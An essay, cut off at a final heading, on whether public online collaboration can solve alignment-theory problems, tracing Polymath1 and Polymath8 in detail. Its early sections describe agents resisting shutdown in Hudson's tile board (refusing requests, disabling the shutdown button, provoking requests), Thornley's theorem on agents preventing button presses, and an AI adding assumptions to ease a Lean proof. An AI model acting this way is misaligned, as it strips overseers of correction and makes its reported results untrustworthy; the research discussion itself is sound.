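# Can open online collaboration solve mathematical problems in AI alignment theory?

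## The problems of alignment theory and the ways of working on them in public

Open online collaboration in mathematics is research that anyone can watch and join. People post half-finished ideas in blog comments, send proofs to a shared code repository, pick questions from public lists of open problems, or compete for cash prizes. The practice took its present form in 2009, when mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help him prove a theorem. AI safety researchers have since tried the same methods on their own mathematical questions.

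AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Most people in the field train and test existing models. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual work on the same problem. One part of it, agent foundations, seeks mathematical definitions of agency, reasoning, decision and abstraction. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, gives a fair idea of the range of theoretical work. Some theorists ask whether an agent that rewrites its own code can keep its goals. Others ask whether different minds learning about the same world form concepts that translate into each other. Still others try to prove that a training procedure becomes safe once it has enough data and computing power.

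### Well-posed and informal problems

Alignment theory has some well-posed problems, meaning questions stated precisely enough that experts would agree whether a given answer solves them. Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias a thousand times and records each half of the rolls separately. The bias summarises what the two records have in common, in the sense that either record alone is enough to estimate it, and anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one record from the other. Some summaries of this kind are fixed functions of the data, while others contain randomness of their own. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study how minds form concepts, conjectured that whenever a summary with randomness approximately meets these two conditions, a fixed function does too, with an error larger by at most a constant factor. A proof or a counterexample would settle this, and a probability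 theorist could supply either without any interest in AI, though how large a constant is acceptable is a matter of judgement.

An informal problem is a question that no one has yet stated mathematically, so judging an answer takes taste. One example is what it means for an agent to accept correction, or, as alignment researchers call it, to be corrigible. Nayebi (2026) explains that designers would not have to write down all of human morality if they could build a system that stays open to correction, shutdown and modification when it goes wrong. But almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because the agent will not achieve the goal once it is switched off.

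Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows the difficulty on a small board of tiles. To reach its target, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the board disables such requests. By default, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If its designers forbid refusal, its best plan is to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it loops back to trigger a request that would not otherwise have come. On this board the designers could also penalise pressing the button, but in the real world nobody can list every way of blocking a signal.

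The behaviour that designers want from an agent in the shutdown problem is easy to recognise but hard to state in general, and the published statements differ enough that an agent could satisfy one and fail another. Thorstad (2026) compares three of them in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Nate Soares and colleagues, who framed the problem in 2015, wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive or manipulate their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as the agents change. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with any shutdown request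 and restricts the problem to chosen circumstances, such as those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the ban on causing requests, since an agent that is about to do great harm perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

More mathematics does not remove the choice. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every update sent through an official channel would never change which actions are best for the agent. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking updates. Hudson then shows how to construct corrigible goals from nearly any ordinary goal. The agent is allowed to refuse updates without penalty. Its reward for each action is the long-run score it predicts for that action if it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Because the agent maximizes only this immediate reward, it has no reason to protect its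 goal for later. Hudson proves that the construction does not reduce performance, provided the same action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a theorem about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward over time. No single reward function meets all five of the formal requirements in the 2015 work across a class of settings where such an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. This does not contradict Hudson's result, because these agents give weight to future rewards and Hudson's give them none. But a judge awarding a prize for "solving corrigibility" would need to choose a definition before checking either proof.

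Researchers in agent foundations normally work on problems that are not yet well-posed. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) writes that he and his colleagues want to use mathematics to understand a real phenomenon, powerful agents, but are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. He therefore distinguishes the work from both ordinary mathematics and ordinary science. His model is the theory of computation. Alan Turing started with an informal question about what computing is and found a definition that captured it, which gave later mathematicians well-posed problems they could work on without building a machine.

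A commenter replied to the essay that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal core. The commenter argued that most elegant mathematics never describes anything practical, and that only experiments can show which part does. Another reader responded with a list of concepts that came from thought before experiment, including Turing machines and information theory. The first commenter's point matters particularly for public collaboration, because a crowd can check whether a theorem follows from a definition, but a correct proof will not show whether the definition captures the intended idea.

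### Four ways of working in public

A Polymath project, named after the series that Gowers began, is an attempt to solve a research problem through many small public contributions on blogs and a wiki, open to anyone. A host states the problem and may suggest an approach. Participants post short remarks as they think of them, including wrong ones, and someone occasionally summarizes the discussion so that newcomers can follow. If a proof emerges, some of the participants write it up. Because the threads record who wrote what, readers can identify the core contributors, the small group that writes most of a project's content.

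Other projects collect proofs that a computer can check. They suit modular problems, which split into parts that people can work on without understanding the whole. Organisers publish a list of statements, volunteers take one each and submit a proof, and a program accepts or rejects it, so nobody needs to know or trust the volunteer. Such projects usually also have a progress measure, a public number or list such as the count of statements still open or the best bound so far.

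Prizes come in two forms, bounties and idea contests. A bounty is money promised in advance for solving a stated problem. It works best when the problem is well-posed, because the sponsor and solver can then agree on whether it has been solved. In an idea contest, judges award prizes to promising proposals for an informal problem. The best-known idea contest in alignment theory was about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check.

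Most public work in alignment theory has no organiser. It happens on LessWrong, a site where people have long discussed AI risk, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site that anyone can read but where only approved members can post directly. An author publishes a definition, a conjecture or a sketch of a proof, and readers vote on it, object, or build on it in their own posts. There may be no journal version and no referee, so finding errors depends heavily on which readers are interested enough to work through the argument.

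### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), that checks every step of a proof written in its language. Formalizing a statement or proof means writing it in that language. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a finished proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The user can also list the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals any placeholder that an author left in place of a step.

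After that, a reader can be about as sure as mathematics allows that the theorem follows from its assumptions exactly as the file states them. This holds whether the author was a professor, an anonymous volunteer or an AI system, and even if no human understands the argument.

Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement means what people intended. In Lean's arithmetic of natural numbers, for example, three minus five equals zero. Someone who copies a conjecture from a paper without noticing this may state a different conjecture, sometimes one with a trivial proof. An assumption that nothing can satisfy is worse, since every conclusion follows from it. An AI system told to finish a proof may also add an assumption that makes its task easier. Only people can decide whether the formal statement is the one they intended, but they usually need to read just the theorem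 and the definitions it uses, which is far less than the whole proof. Two people can also formalize the same conjecture separately and then prove that their versions agree.

This division of labour works very well for Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture but helps only a little with corrigibility. Someone could translate Hudson's theorem into Lean to check the proof, but that would not help determine whether Hudson's definition captures what it means to accept correction.

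### The size of the field

Few people work on any of this. Arb Research's December 2025 survey has nine headings under theory and estimates full-time staff for eight of them. Six of the estimates are "1-10". The other two are five to ten people for the search for guarantees in the limit of large resources, and three for the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a general mathematical theory of agents and their alignment. The estimates add up to between 14 and 73, but that total counts some people twice (Wentworth and Lorell, for instance, appear under two headings) and leaves out agent foundations proper, for which the survey lists eight names and no estimate. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so the figures support nothing more precise than "a few dozen people".

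*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts organisations instead, and estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time staff. Its table labels three active groups as agent foundations: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed separately as a theory group, has four. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 and for years the main home of agent foundations, is listed in the technical table as closing in 2024 and elsewhere as an advocacy group. These figures are probably low. The analyst guessed staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and one commenter estimated from earlier revisions that the true totals might be 1.5 to 2 times as high. A count of organisations can also easily miss independent researchers, who write much of the forum material.

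The largest change since then came in 2026, when researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute founded the nonprofit Resolution. Its founders observed that no large alignment organisation focused on theory. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, about as many people as Arb Research could find in all of alignment theory. Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on its need for computing power.

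Resolution is based partly on the expectation that people scattered across the internet won't do this work fast enough. Its founders plan to publish openly by default, but they argue that science moves fastest when very talented researchers share a building and talk regularly. They say groups that exchange ideas every six months would get through very few rounds before superintelligent AI arrives. They expect AI systems to do much of the proving, but think these systems still lack the judgement to pick out which theorems are worth proving. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

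The small size of the field limits open collaboration most when a problem is still informal. Such a problem draws mainly on people who already know what a definition is needed for, and there may be only a few dozen of them. Any mathematician with the right skills can work on a well-posed conjecture, even without having read about alignment.

### Three tests of success

The first step in assessing a public project strictly is to check whether anyone proved something, because long comment threads are easy to mistake for results. A theorem, counterexample or better bound counts if referees, independent experts or a proof assistant have checked it. A prize for a promising idea does not count as a proof, though it may have led to one later.

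It also matters whether the result would have come as soon without the crowd. The evidence for this can only be indirect: how much of the work the core contributors did, whether they were specialists already working on the problem, whether a rival was close to solving it, and whether any step came from someone the organisers would never have thought to ask. If three experts wrote nearly everything, the project may still have been worthwhile, but it was closer to an ordinary collaboration conducted in public.

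The last test is whether the result mattered for the question behind it. Unlike many theorems in pure mathematics, a theorem in alignment theory stands in for an informal question, so people can accept the proof while disagreeing about its importance. For example, Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent will reliably act to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed when it satisfies six assumptions and prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed. Thorstad does not dispute the derivation or five of the assumptions, but he questions how much depends on the sixth, that the agent cares only about what results and is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button. He concludes that the existing arguments, including this theorem, need substantial further assumptions to show that a dangerous AI system would be hard to switch off.

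## Polymath1: a theorem proved in blog comments, and who did the work

On 27 January 2009, Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medalist, published a blog post asking whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. He had been reading a talk on doing science online that the physicist Michael Nielsen had posted the day before. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective on a later project, misdates Gowers's post to January 2007.

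Mathematicians could already share work that splits into many pieces, such as searching for large primes on thousands of idle computers. Gowers asked about problems that do not split up naturally, which mathematicians usually tackle alone or in groups of two or three.

He gave three reasons why a crowd might do better. Solving a problem sometimes takes a lucky idea, and a large group is more likely to have one. People also know different things, including small tricks that nobody writes down, so a reader may see at once that a proposed lemma is false when its proposer would have needed weeks to find out. Finally, some mathematicians like to suggest ideas, while others prefer to criticise them, work out details or organise muddled ideas, and in a large group each can do what suits them. Nielsen, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, a commentary on the post, added that research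 constantly produces minor conjectures that the right person could settle in minutes, but that finding that person is slow.

Gowers also had an answer for people who feared having their ideas stolen. Every comment would be public and dated, so anyone with a good idea would want to post it before somebody else did. He did not expect this to work for every problem. He wanted one of intermediate importance, because he thought few people would share their best ideas about the Riemann hypothesis and few would bother with a very minor question.

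### The density Hales-Jewett theorem

The problem he chose is easiest to picture on a tic-tac-toe board. The rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 3, so each square has a two-digit name between 11 and 33. The goal is to fill as many squares as possible without completing a line of three. Leaving the diagonal 11, 22, 33 empty allows six of the nine squares to be filled. Seven is impossible, because each of the three rows needs an empty square.

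The same game makes sense in more dimensions. A board with n dimensions has 3ⁿ squares, each named by a string of n digits. According to the density Hales-Jewett theorem, the largest fraction of the board that anyone can fill without completing a line shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The theorem holds even for a restricted kind of line, called a combinatorial line. Its three strings come from a template with stars in place of one or more digits, by changing all the stars to 1, then all to 2, then all to 3. For example, 2\*1\* gives 2111, 2212 and 2313. On the ordinary board, the combinatorial lines are the rows, the columns and the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal (13, 22, 31) does not count, because one digit rises while the other falls. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Computer Science/Discrete Mathematics Seminar I* announcement has the precise statement: for every δ > 0, if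 n is large enough, any set of at least δ3ⁿ strings contains a combinatorial line.

Counting the lines makes this plausible. There are 4ⁿ − 3ⁿ combinatorial lines, so in 20 dimensions the board has more than 300 lines for every square. This is far from a proof, since a clever arrangement might still avoid them all.

Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson proved in 1991 that no such arrangement exists. They used ergodic theory, the study of how dynamical systems behave in the long run, but their method gave no effective bound on how large n has to be. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, meaning one that uses only direct combinatorial arguments, though such a proof could still be hard to find.

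Rehmeyer's *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2010) gives several reasons why this was a favourable target. Participants could be certain the statement was true. Closely related theorems had elementary proofs, so this one probably did too. The result also mattered to many mathematicians and computer scientists, partly because the full theorem, which allows more than three digits, implies Szemerédi's theorem. That theorem guarantees that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. The example above illustrates the link, since the digits of 2111, 2212 and 2313 add up to 5, 7 and 9, which are evenly spaced. In a comment quoted in Healthy Algorithms' *Gowers's Polymath Experiment* (2009), Terence Tao noted that Szemerédi's theorem had been a key tool in his work with Ben Green on evenly spaced sequences of primes.

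Gowers then narrowed the task to strings of three digits and to one approach, which he described in advance. The project would succeed if participants either made the approach work or explained why it had to fail. People who joined on the first day therefore had a specific problem to work on.

### The rules

Gowers proposed twelve ground rules and revised them into fifteen after several days of discussion. He encouraged short, tentative remarks and asked participants to limit each comment to a single idea, make it clear enough for others to build on, and politely point out any flaws they saw.

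Gowers hoped for a solution in which no individual had to think very hard. The most unusual rule discouraged long work in private. Someone who thought they could answer a question in two weeks alone was supposed to explain why, wait to see whether the group answered it sooner, and work alone only if the others agreed. Anyone who wanted to write out a technical argument was supposed to announce it first, and ideally produce a short statement that others could use without reading the proof. Any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym with a link to the whole discussion, even if a few people had supplied most of the ideas.

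In *‘But this is blog maths’*, a sociological study of the threads, Barany (2010) describes the ban on private calculation as more a guiding principle than a strict rule. Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist who became one of the main contributors, told Rehmeyer that he thought for four or five hours a day to come up with one small idea or question.

### From the first comment to the paper

The discussion opened on 1 February. The Mathematical Association of America (2009) reported that the first replies came from the mathematician Jozsef Solymosi, an Arizona schoolteacher named Jason Dyer, and Tao. After a week, Nielsen counted nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments from about 14 people.

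The blog soon became hard to follow, so the participants numbered their comments and divided the discussion into threads, each with its own block of a hundred numbers. Tao hosted a thread on his own blog about the exact answers for small boards and set up a reading group on the background papers. Nielsen created a wiki for reference material. Later, after a poll, Gowers allowed replies directly beneath individual comments.

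The group's final proof did not use the approach Gowers had proposed. It works by contradiction. Suppose a set fills a fraction δ of a very large board and contains no combinatorial line. The participants showed that the board contains a smaller board of the same kind on which the set is denser, by an amount that depends only on δ. The smaller board still has many dimensions, and the set still contains no line there, so the argument applies again. After enough rounds the set would have to fill more than the whole board, which is impossible.

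On 10 March Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The participants had gone beyond the original goal, extending the argument from three digits to any number, which also gave a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem. Gowers called the extension a huge surprise, because in similar problems the step from three to four had been much harder.

Writing up the proof took longer than finding its outline. The argument was spread over hundreds of comments, and O'Donnell did most of the work of turning it into a paper. The group posted the paper in October 2009 under the name D.H.J. Polymath, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2012. Unlike the 1991 proof, the new one gives an explicit, though enormous, bound on n. The result may not lead to much further work. Gowers told Rehmeyer that a result can be so satisfactory that it finishes a story.

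### Who did the work

Gowers had hoped for dozens of contributors. Rehmeyer counts 27 commenters, but the group shrank to about six once they had found a productive approach. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) describes the six as professional mathematicians and "usual suspects" in the field. *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) quotes Gowers as saying that he knew all of the final handful personally. These core contributors could, in principle, have worked together by email.

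Gowers blamed the way the work was organised. In a post that Nielsen quotes, he admitted he had not foreseen that people would need to understand the big picture to make even a small contribution. Keeping up took hours. Boris Bukh, a Cambridge mathematician who made important early contributions, stopped after a few days because of the time it took and because he felt he was repeating others' work. Nielsen guessed that the project was close to the size at which people spend their effort following the conversation instead of working on the problem.

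A small group also wrote most of the text. Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, collected every post from five numbered Polymath projects they classed as published. For Polymath1 they found 1,867 posts by 118 people between February and July 2009. These totals are much larger than Rehmeyer's, probably because they cover a longer period and include discussion of procedure. In four of the five projects, the most active tenth of participants wrote about 80% of the posts. In Polymath1, that means roughly 12 people wrote 1,500 posts, and the other 106 wrote three or four each on average. In Polymath4, the most active fifth wrote 80%.

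Gargiulo and colleagues then asked who changed the direction of the discussion. They searched each post for about 25,000 mathematical terms, taken mostly from the titles of Wikipedia articles. A post scored highly if its terms differed from those in the posts just before it but resembled those in the posts that followed. The score is −ξ log ν, where ξ measures the similarity to later posts and ν the similarity to earlier ones. They called the highest-scoring quarter of posts innovative and checked whether each group of participants had written a larger share of these than of all posts.

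| Project | Problem | Posts | People | Group that stood out for innovative posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Density Hales-Jewett theorem | 1,867 | 118 | Most active |
| Polymath4 | Finding primes without randomness | 545 | 63 | Most active |
| Polymath5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 2,586 | 107 | Occasional |
| Polymath8 | Gaps between primes | 3,363 | 199 | Most active |
| Polymath15 | De Bruijn–Newman constant | 1,021 | 57 | Second most active |

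So occasional participants can redirect a project, but the clearest case is Polymath5, whose participants had stopped by the end of 2012 without a solution, though their results contributed to the one found in 2015. In Polymath1, the people who posted most also introduced more than their share of new directions. The score has weaknesses as a measure of mathematical value. A mistaken idea that occupied everyone for a week would score high, while a comment that completed the proof in familiar terms might score low.

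Gargiulo and colleagues also found that, across the five projects, the number of posts in a day rose roughly as the number of participants to the power 1.46, so twice as many people wrote about 2.75 times as many posts. The most active members also wrote more when more occasional participants were around. The researchers conclude that occasional participants made the core more productive, though more posts do not necessarily mean more mathematics. Their explanation may be right, but a promising idea would also draw in visitors and excite the regulars on the same day, and the correlation cannot separate the two explanations.

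Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The Polymath Project*, looked more closely at Polymath1 and were more positive about the wider group. They agree that a few people wrote most of the content, but found that almost everyone contributed something influential. According to Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*, Cranshaw and Kittur started from the milestones listed on the project's wiki and mapped which comments referred to which. A comment counted as important if it was a milestone, helped to produce one, set off many replies or usefully connected other contributions. Some people made only a few comments, but very important ones. Contributors' academic standing, estimated from citations, did not predict how much or how usefully they wrote.

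This is the best evidence that opening the project to everyone mattered. It is weaker than it seems, because a comment can prompt many replies without bringing a proof any closer, and because the participants compiled the list of milestones from March onwards, when they could already see which lines of thought had worked.

Cranshaw and Kittur also found that leadership was important. They defined leaders as people who summarised progress, judged publicly what was worth pursuing and contributed heavily to the proof. Gowers and Tao clearly fitted this definition, and a third person possibly did. Because the definition includes heavy contribution, it is unsurprising that leaders turned out to matter, but Barany's reading of the threads supports the importance of the other two roles. Comments arrived at more than twenty a day, and participants relied on frequent assessments from Gowers and Tao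 to decide which ideas deserved attention. Both men are Fields medallists and were willing to read everything, and another group could copy the rules without having such leaders.

The openness had limits too. Most of the core group joined very early, and Cranshaw and Kittur suggest that latecomers struggled to work out what to read, which tasks were available and what background they needed. Barany adds that the project favoured mathematicians who already followed blogs. He was studying the history of mathematics at Cambridge, where Gowers was running the project, but did not hear of it until July.

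None of these studies can show whether six specialists working privately would have taken longer. Gowers thought the crowd saved time, because someone could often see why an idea would fail before its author had spent days on the calculation. Tim Austin, a mathematician outside the core group, had released his own proof of the theorem by 20 March. He described Polymath1 as crucial to it, but his speed also suggests that other experts were close to a proof once the ideas were available.

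A fair comparison would need a set of similar problems that small private groups had tackled, and researchers have not assembled one. Varshney's *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) compares the structure of the Polymath1 discussion with that of five proofs from ancient Greek geometry. Pease and colleagues object that this compares the discovery of one proof with the finished text of others, which are on different subjects and from a very different period.

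Polymath1 attracted most of the attention because it succeeded, and Gargiulo and colleagues left out projects that produced no paper. If failed projects had equally active leaders and equally helpful visitors, neither feature explains success. The posts also don't record O'Donnell's hours of thinking, private conversations, or the people who read the threads without writing anything. Inverse's *Dream Teams* reports that Kittur called the project "a bit of a perfect storm" because it began when people were experimenting with new ways of communicating online.

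### Olympiad problems and the search for breakthroughs

Each summer from 2009 to 2012, Tao ran a smaller version of the experiment, called a mini-polymath. Each time, volunteers worked together on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They knew that a solution existed and that it required no advanced mathematics.

Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, studied the third one. The problem concerns a finite set of points, no three of them in a straight line. A line through one point turns clockwise until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The task is to show that for some starting position every point serves as a pivot infinitely often. Twenty-seven people solved it in 74 minutes with 174 comments. Martin and Pease classed a third of the comments as examples or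 counterexamples, another fifth as conjectures, and only 14% as mainly about proof. Early on, the word "windmill" in the problem led several people to picture a blade extending from the pivot in one direction instead of a full line. Their apparent counterexamples exposed the mistake.

As many people commented in those 74 minutes as Rehmeyer counted in the whole of Polymath1. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (2016), compared the two kinds of project systematically and found that a smaller share of participants dominated the discussions in research projects. They attribute this to the leading contributors standing out more in research. The accounts from Polymath1 suggest a simpler cause, that far fewer people have the time to understand a research problem.

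Kloumann and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have spotted the breakthroughs as they happened. They trained programs to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The programs did clearly better than simple baselines and about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, though the task was not easy for either. A comment's wording was a better guide than the replies to it or the discussion before it. A host therefore cannot rely on the crowd's reactions to find the best ideas, and somebody who understands the problem has to read the comments. Kloumann and colleagues warn against generalising too far, since the Polymath rules encouraged quick, incremental posts that may not resemble ordinary research.

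In CrowdMath, a programme inspired by Polymath, high school students and undergraduates work on unsolved problems in a public forum. Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdMath*, traced 164 results from the programme's first ten years, mostly in combinatorics and graph theory. They linked 81 of these to only one post each, and the longest chain had 25 posts. Even in a forum designed for collaboration, many results came from one person posting a complete argument, although that person may have learned from other threads.

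Muckatira and colleagues also tested six AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the discussions. The models predicted the next post with 83 to 88% accuracy. They were much worse at classifying posts as completed results, partial progress, mistaken proofs or corrections. The best model scored 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better. Proof assistants can't do this task instead, because they can't identify promising ideas that are still unfinished.

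## Polymath8: lowering the bound on gaps between primes

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had published little in number theory for over a decade, announced a proof that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70,000,000. The twin prime conjecture is the same statement with 2 in place of 70,000,000. Nobody before Zhang had proved any such finite bound. He wrote that his figure was not the best possible and left others to lower it.

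A week after Zhang's paper appeared, Mark Lewko remarked on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, that replacing one crude estimate lowered the bound to 63,374,611. Tim Trudgian got it below 60 million in a short preprint, and on 30 May Scott Morrison lowered it slightly further in a blog post, where readers added their own improvements in the comments. Terence Tao had meant to spend a few minutes on the problem but kept coming back because, as he explains in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, ten minutes of work offered a chance to hold the world record, however briefly. In early June he and others retroactively made Morrison's post the first thread of Polymath8, a project to understand Zhang's argument and get the lowest possible bound out of it.

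### From a tuple to a bound

Zhang's proof is about patterns of numbers. Adding a whole number n to each entry of the pattern (0, 2, 4) gives n, n + 2 and n + 4. One of these is always divisible by 3, so all three are prime only at 3, 5 and 7. The entries of (0, 2, 6) leave remainders 0, 2 and 0 on division by 3, so some values of n give no multiples of 3, and all three numbers are prime at 5, 7, 11, at 11, 13, 17 and at 17, 19, 23. A list of k increasing whole numbers is an admissible k-tuple if, for every prime p, the entries miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. The pattern (0, 2, 6) is therefore admissible, while (0, 2, 4) fails for p = 3.

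Number theorists expect every admissible tuple to have infinitely many shifts in which all the entries are prime. Zhang proved the weaker result that, for k = 3,500,000, infinitely many shifts of any admissible k-tuple contain at least two primes. Those two primes cannot be further apart than the first and last entries, so the width of the tuple is a bound on the gap. Zhang's tuple consisted of 3,500,000 consecutive primes and was less than 70,000,000 wide. Finding a narrower tuple of the same size or proving the theorem for a smaller k would lower the bound.

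The method for finding two primes in a tuple goes back to Dan Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım in 2005, and Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, sets it out. Give every n between x and 2x a weight ν(n), which is never negative and is larger where the shifted tuple looks likely to contain primes. Let P(n) be the number of primes in the tuple shifted by n, and add up

ν(n) × (P(n) − 1)

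over all n in the range. If the total is positive, then P(n) is greater than 1 for some n, so that shift contains at least two primes.

Estimating the total is the hard part, because it requires knowing how evenly the primes fall among the possible remainders on division by a number q. With q = 10, for example, primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. The older Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem shows that this distribution is close to even on average for q up to roughly the square root of x, which was not quite enough for the 2005 method. Zhang went slightly beyond that range by considering only values of q whose prime factors are all small.

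### The production line

Gowers had found in Polymath1 that people needed the big picture before they could contribute. Zhang's argument was easier to divide into separate tasks. By mid-June, Tao writes, the participants had settled into five groups that worked like a factory production line. One group improved the estimates that Zhang called Type I and Type II, using fairly standard methods. Another worked on the Type III estimates, which need deeper results from algebraic geometry. A third combined all of these into a single statement about how evenly the primes are distributed. A fourth, the sieve group, turned that statement into a value of k, and the fifth searched by computer for the narrowest admissible tuple of size k.

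An improvement at any stage therefore led to a new bound. If someone improved a Type I estimate, the third group derived a stronger distribution statement, the sieve group used it to get a smaller k, and the tuple group announced the new record. For several weeks this happened daily. Later the participants automated much of the process. A few lines of code calculated k from a distribution statement, and an online database listed the narrowest known tuple for every k up to 5,000.

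| Source of the gain | k | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's theorem | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Narrower tuple of the same size (Morrison) | 3,500,000 | 59,470,640 |
| More careful numerical work | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| Best choice of a function in the sieve | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| Pintz's preprint, with arithmetic corrected | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| Better estimates and a more efficient sieve | 632 | 4,680 |

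The early gains relied on only the first two pages of Zhang's paper, but later progress required specialists. When k fell to about 6,000, a previously ignored error term became significant, and Pintz, who had been following the project from outside, found a way to nearly eliminate it. Étienne Fouvry, Emmanuel Kowalski, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson contributed a simpler and stronger treatment of the Type III estimates, based on their earlier research.

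Michel thinks it highly probable that without Polymath8 his group would never have published that technical improvement and would eventually have forgotten it. Andrew Sutherland, a computational number theorist at MIT, joined because the search for narrow tuples was nearly self-contained and suited his skills, although Zhang's techniques were well outside his main field. An organiser would have struggled to recruit several of these people in advance.

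The participants stopped after about three months, with the bound at 4,680. The first full write-up was 163 pages long, about three times as long as Zhang's paper, and Tao notes that no one had needed to absorb all of it during the research, which made checking it harder. Kowalski went through the whole text line by line, recalculated every constant and found one minor mistake. The referees then found a few more. Kowalski warned that a similar paper written without strong guidance like Tao's could contain serious errors, because authors who write separate sections may not fully understand the rest.

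### Maynard's method and the second phase

James Maynard was a graduate student working on closely related problems when Zhang's result came out. He read several of Tao's posts to help him study the result but did not join the project, and he intended to avoid topics that would compete with it. Then he returned to ideas from months earlier for changing the 2005 sieve and saw how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped him. In late October, while the Polymath participants were proofreading, he announced a bound of 700, which he soon lowered to 600.

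Maynard's method was also simpler. It needed only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, not the new distribution estimates that were the hardest part of both Zhang's paper and the Polymath one. It also gave the first proof that clusters of any given number of primes keep appearing within a bounded distance. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently, though without the same numerical results. The two agreed to publish separately and then work with the other participants on a second phase, Polymath8b.

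The new method turns the choice of weights into a problem in calculus. Each set of weights comes from a function F of k variables that are never negative and add up to at most 1. I is the integral of F², and J is the result of integrating F over one variable, squaring, and integrating over the rest. The efficiency of the sieve, M_k, is the largest value kJ/I can reach. If M_k is greater than 4, infinitely many shifts of any admissible k-tuple contain at least two primes. M_k only needs to be greater than 2 if the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture holds, because the primes would then be much more evenly distributed than anyone has proved.

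Participants first made Maynard's code faster and ran it on more powerful computers, which cut the bound from 600 to about 300. The conditional bound, which assumes the conjecture, was harder to lower. Maynard had reached 12, and going lower meant getting the efficiency for k = 4 above 2. It rose from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951 but stayed below 2 for weeks. The participants then found what they called the epsilon trick. They let the variables of F add up to slightly more than 1, but in return had to calculate J over a slightly smaller region. Together, these changes raised the efficiency to 2.018.

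Under a stronger form of the conjecture, that gave a gap of at most 8, and further refinements for k = 3 lowered it to 6, the width of (0, 2, 6). Sieves alone cannot go lower because of a known limitation called the parity obstruction. Without assuming any conjecture, the participants lowered the bound to 246, the width of the narrowest admissible 50-tuple. By early May 2014 further progress seemed to require enormous computation, and the participants declared victory. A computer has since checked the bound of 246. Axiom Math's *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* covers most of Maynard's paper and the part of the Polymath8b paper that the bound depends on.

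The two breakthrough ideas came from Zhang and Maynard, each working alone. Polymath8's participants explained each idea publicly and used it to prove much smaller bounds. They also produced a new idea of their own, the epsilon trick, but it was an extension of Maynard's method. Within months, the project's best bound no longer depended on its hardest work, the distribution estimates from the first phase. Participants tried combining those estimates with Maynard's sieve, which helped with larger clusters of primes but did not improve the bound for pairs. In August 2026 Julia Stadlmann, working alone, adapted those estimates and some of her own to lower the bound for pairs to 240, the first improvement in twelve years.

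Polymath8's volunteers were thorough mainly about the number everyone was watching, the bound for pairs of primes. In *Clusters of primes revisited*, Lewulis (2026) replaced the project's polynomials with a simple family of functions inspired by one that Maynard had used. This made hardly any difference for pairs. At k = 53, without the epsilon trick, the efficiency rose from 3.986 to 3.990, still short of 4. For three primes, however, the bound fell from the project's 398,130 to 31,140. Lewulis had help from AI models, so better tools may explain part of the gain. Even so, volunteers seem to concentrate their effort on whatever is used to measure progress.

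### Time, mistakes and credit

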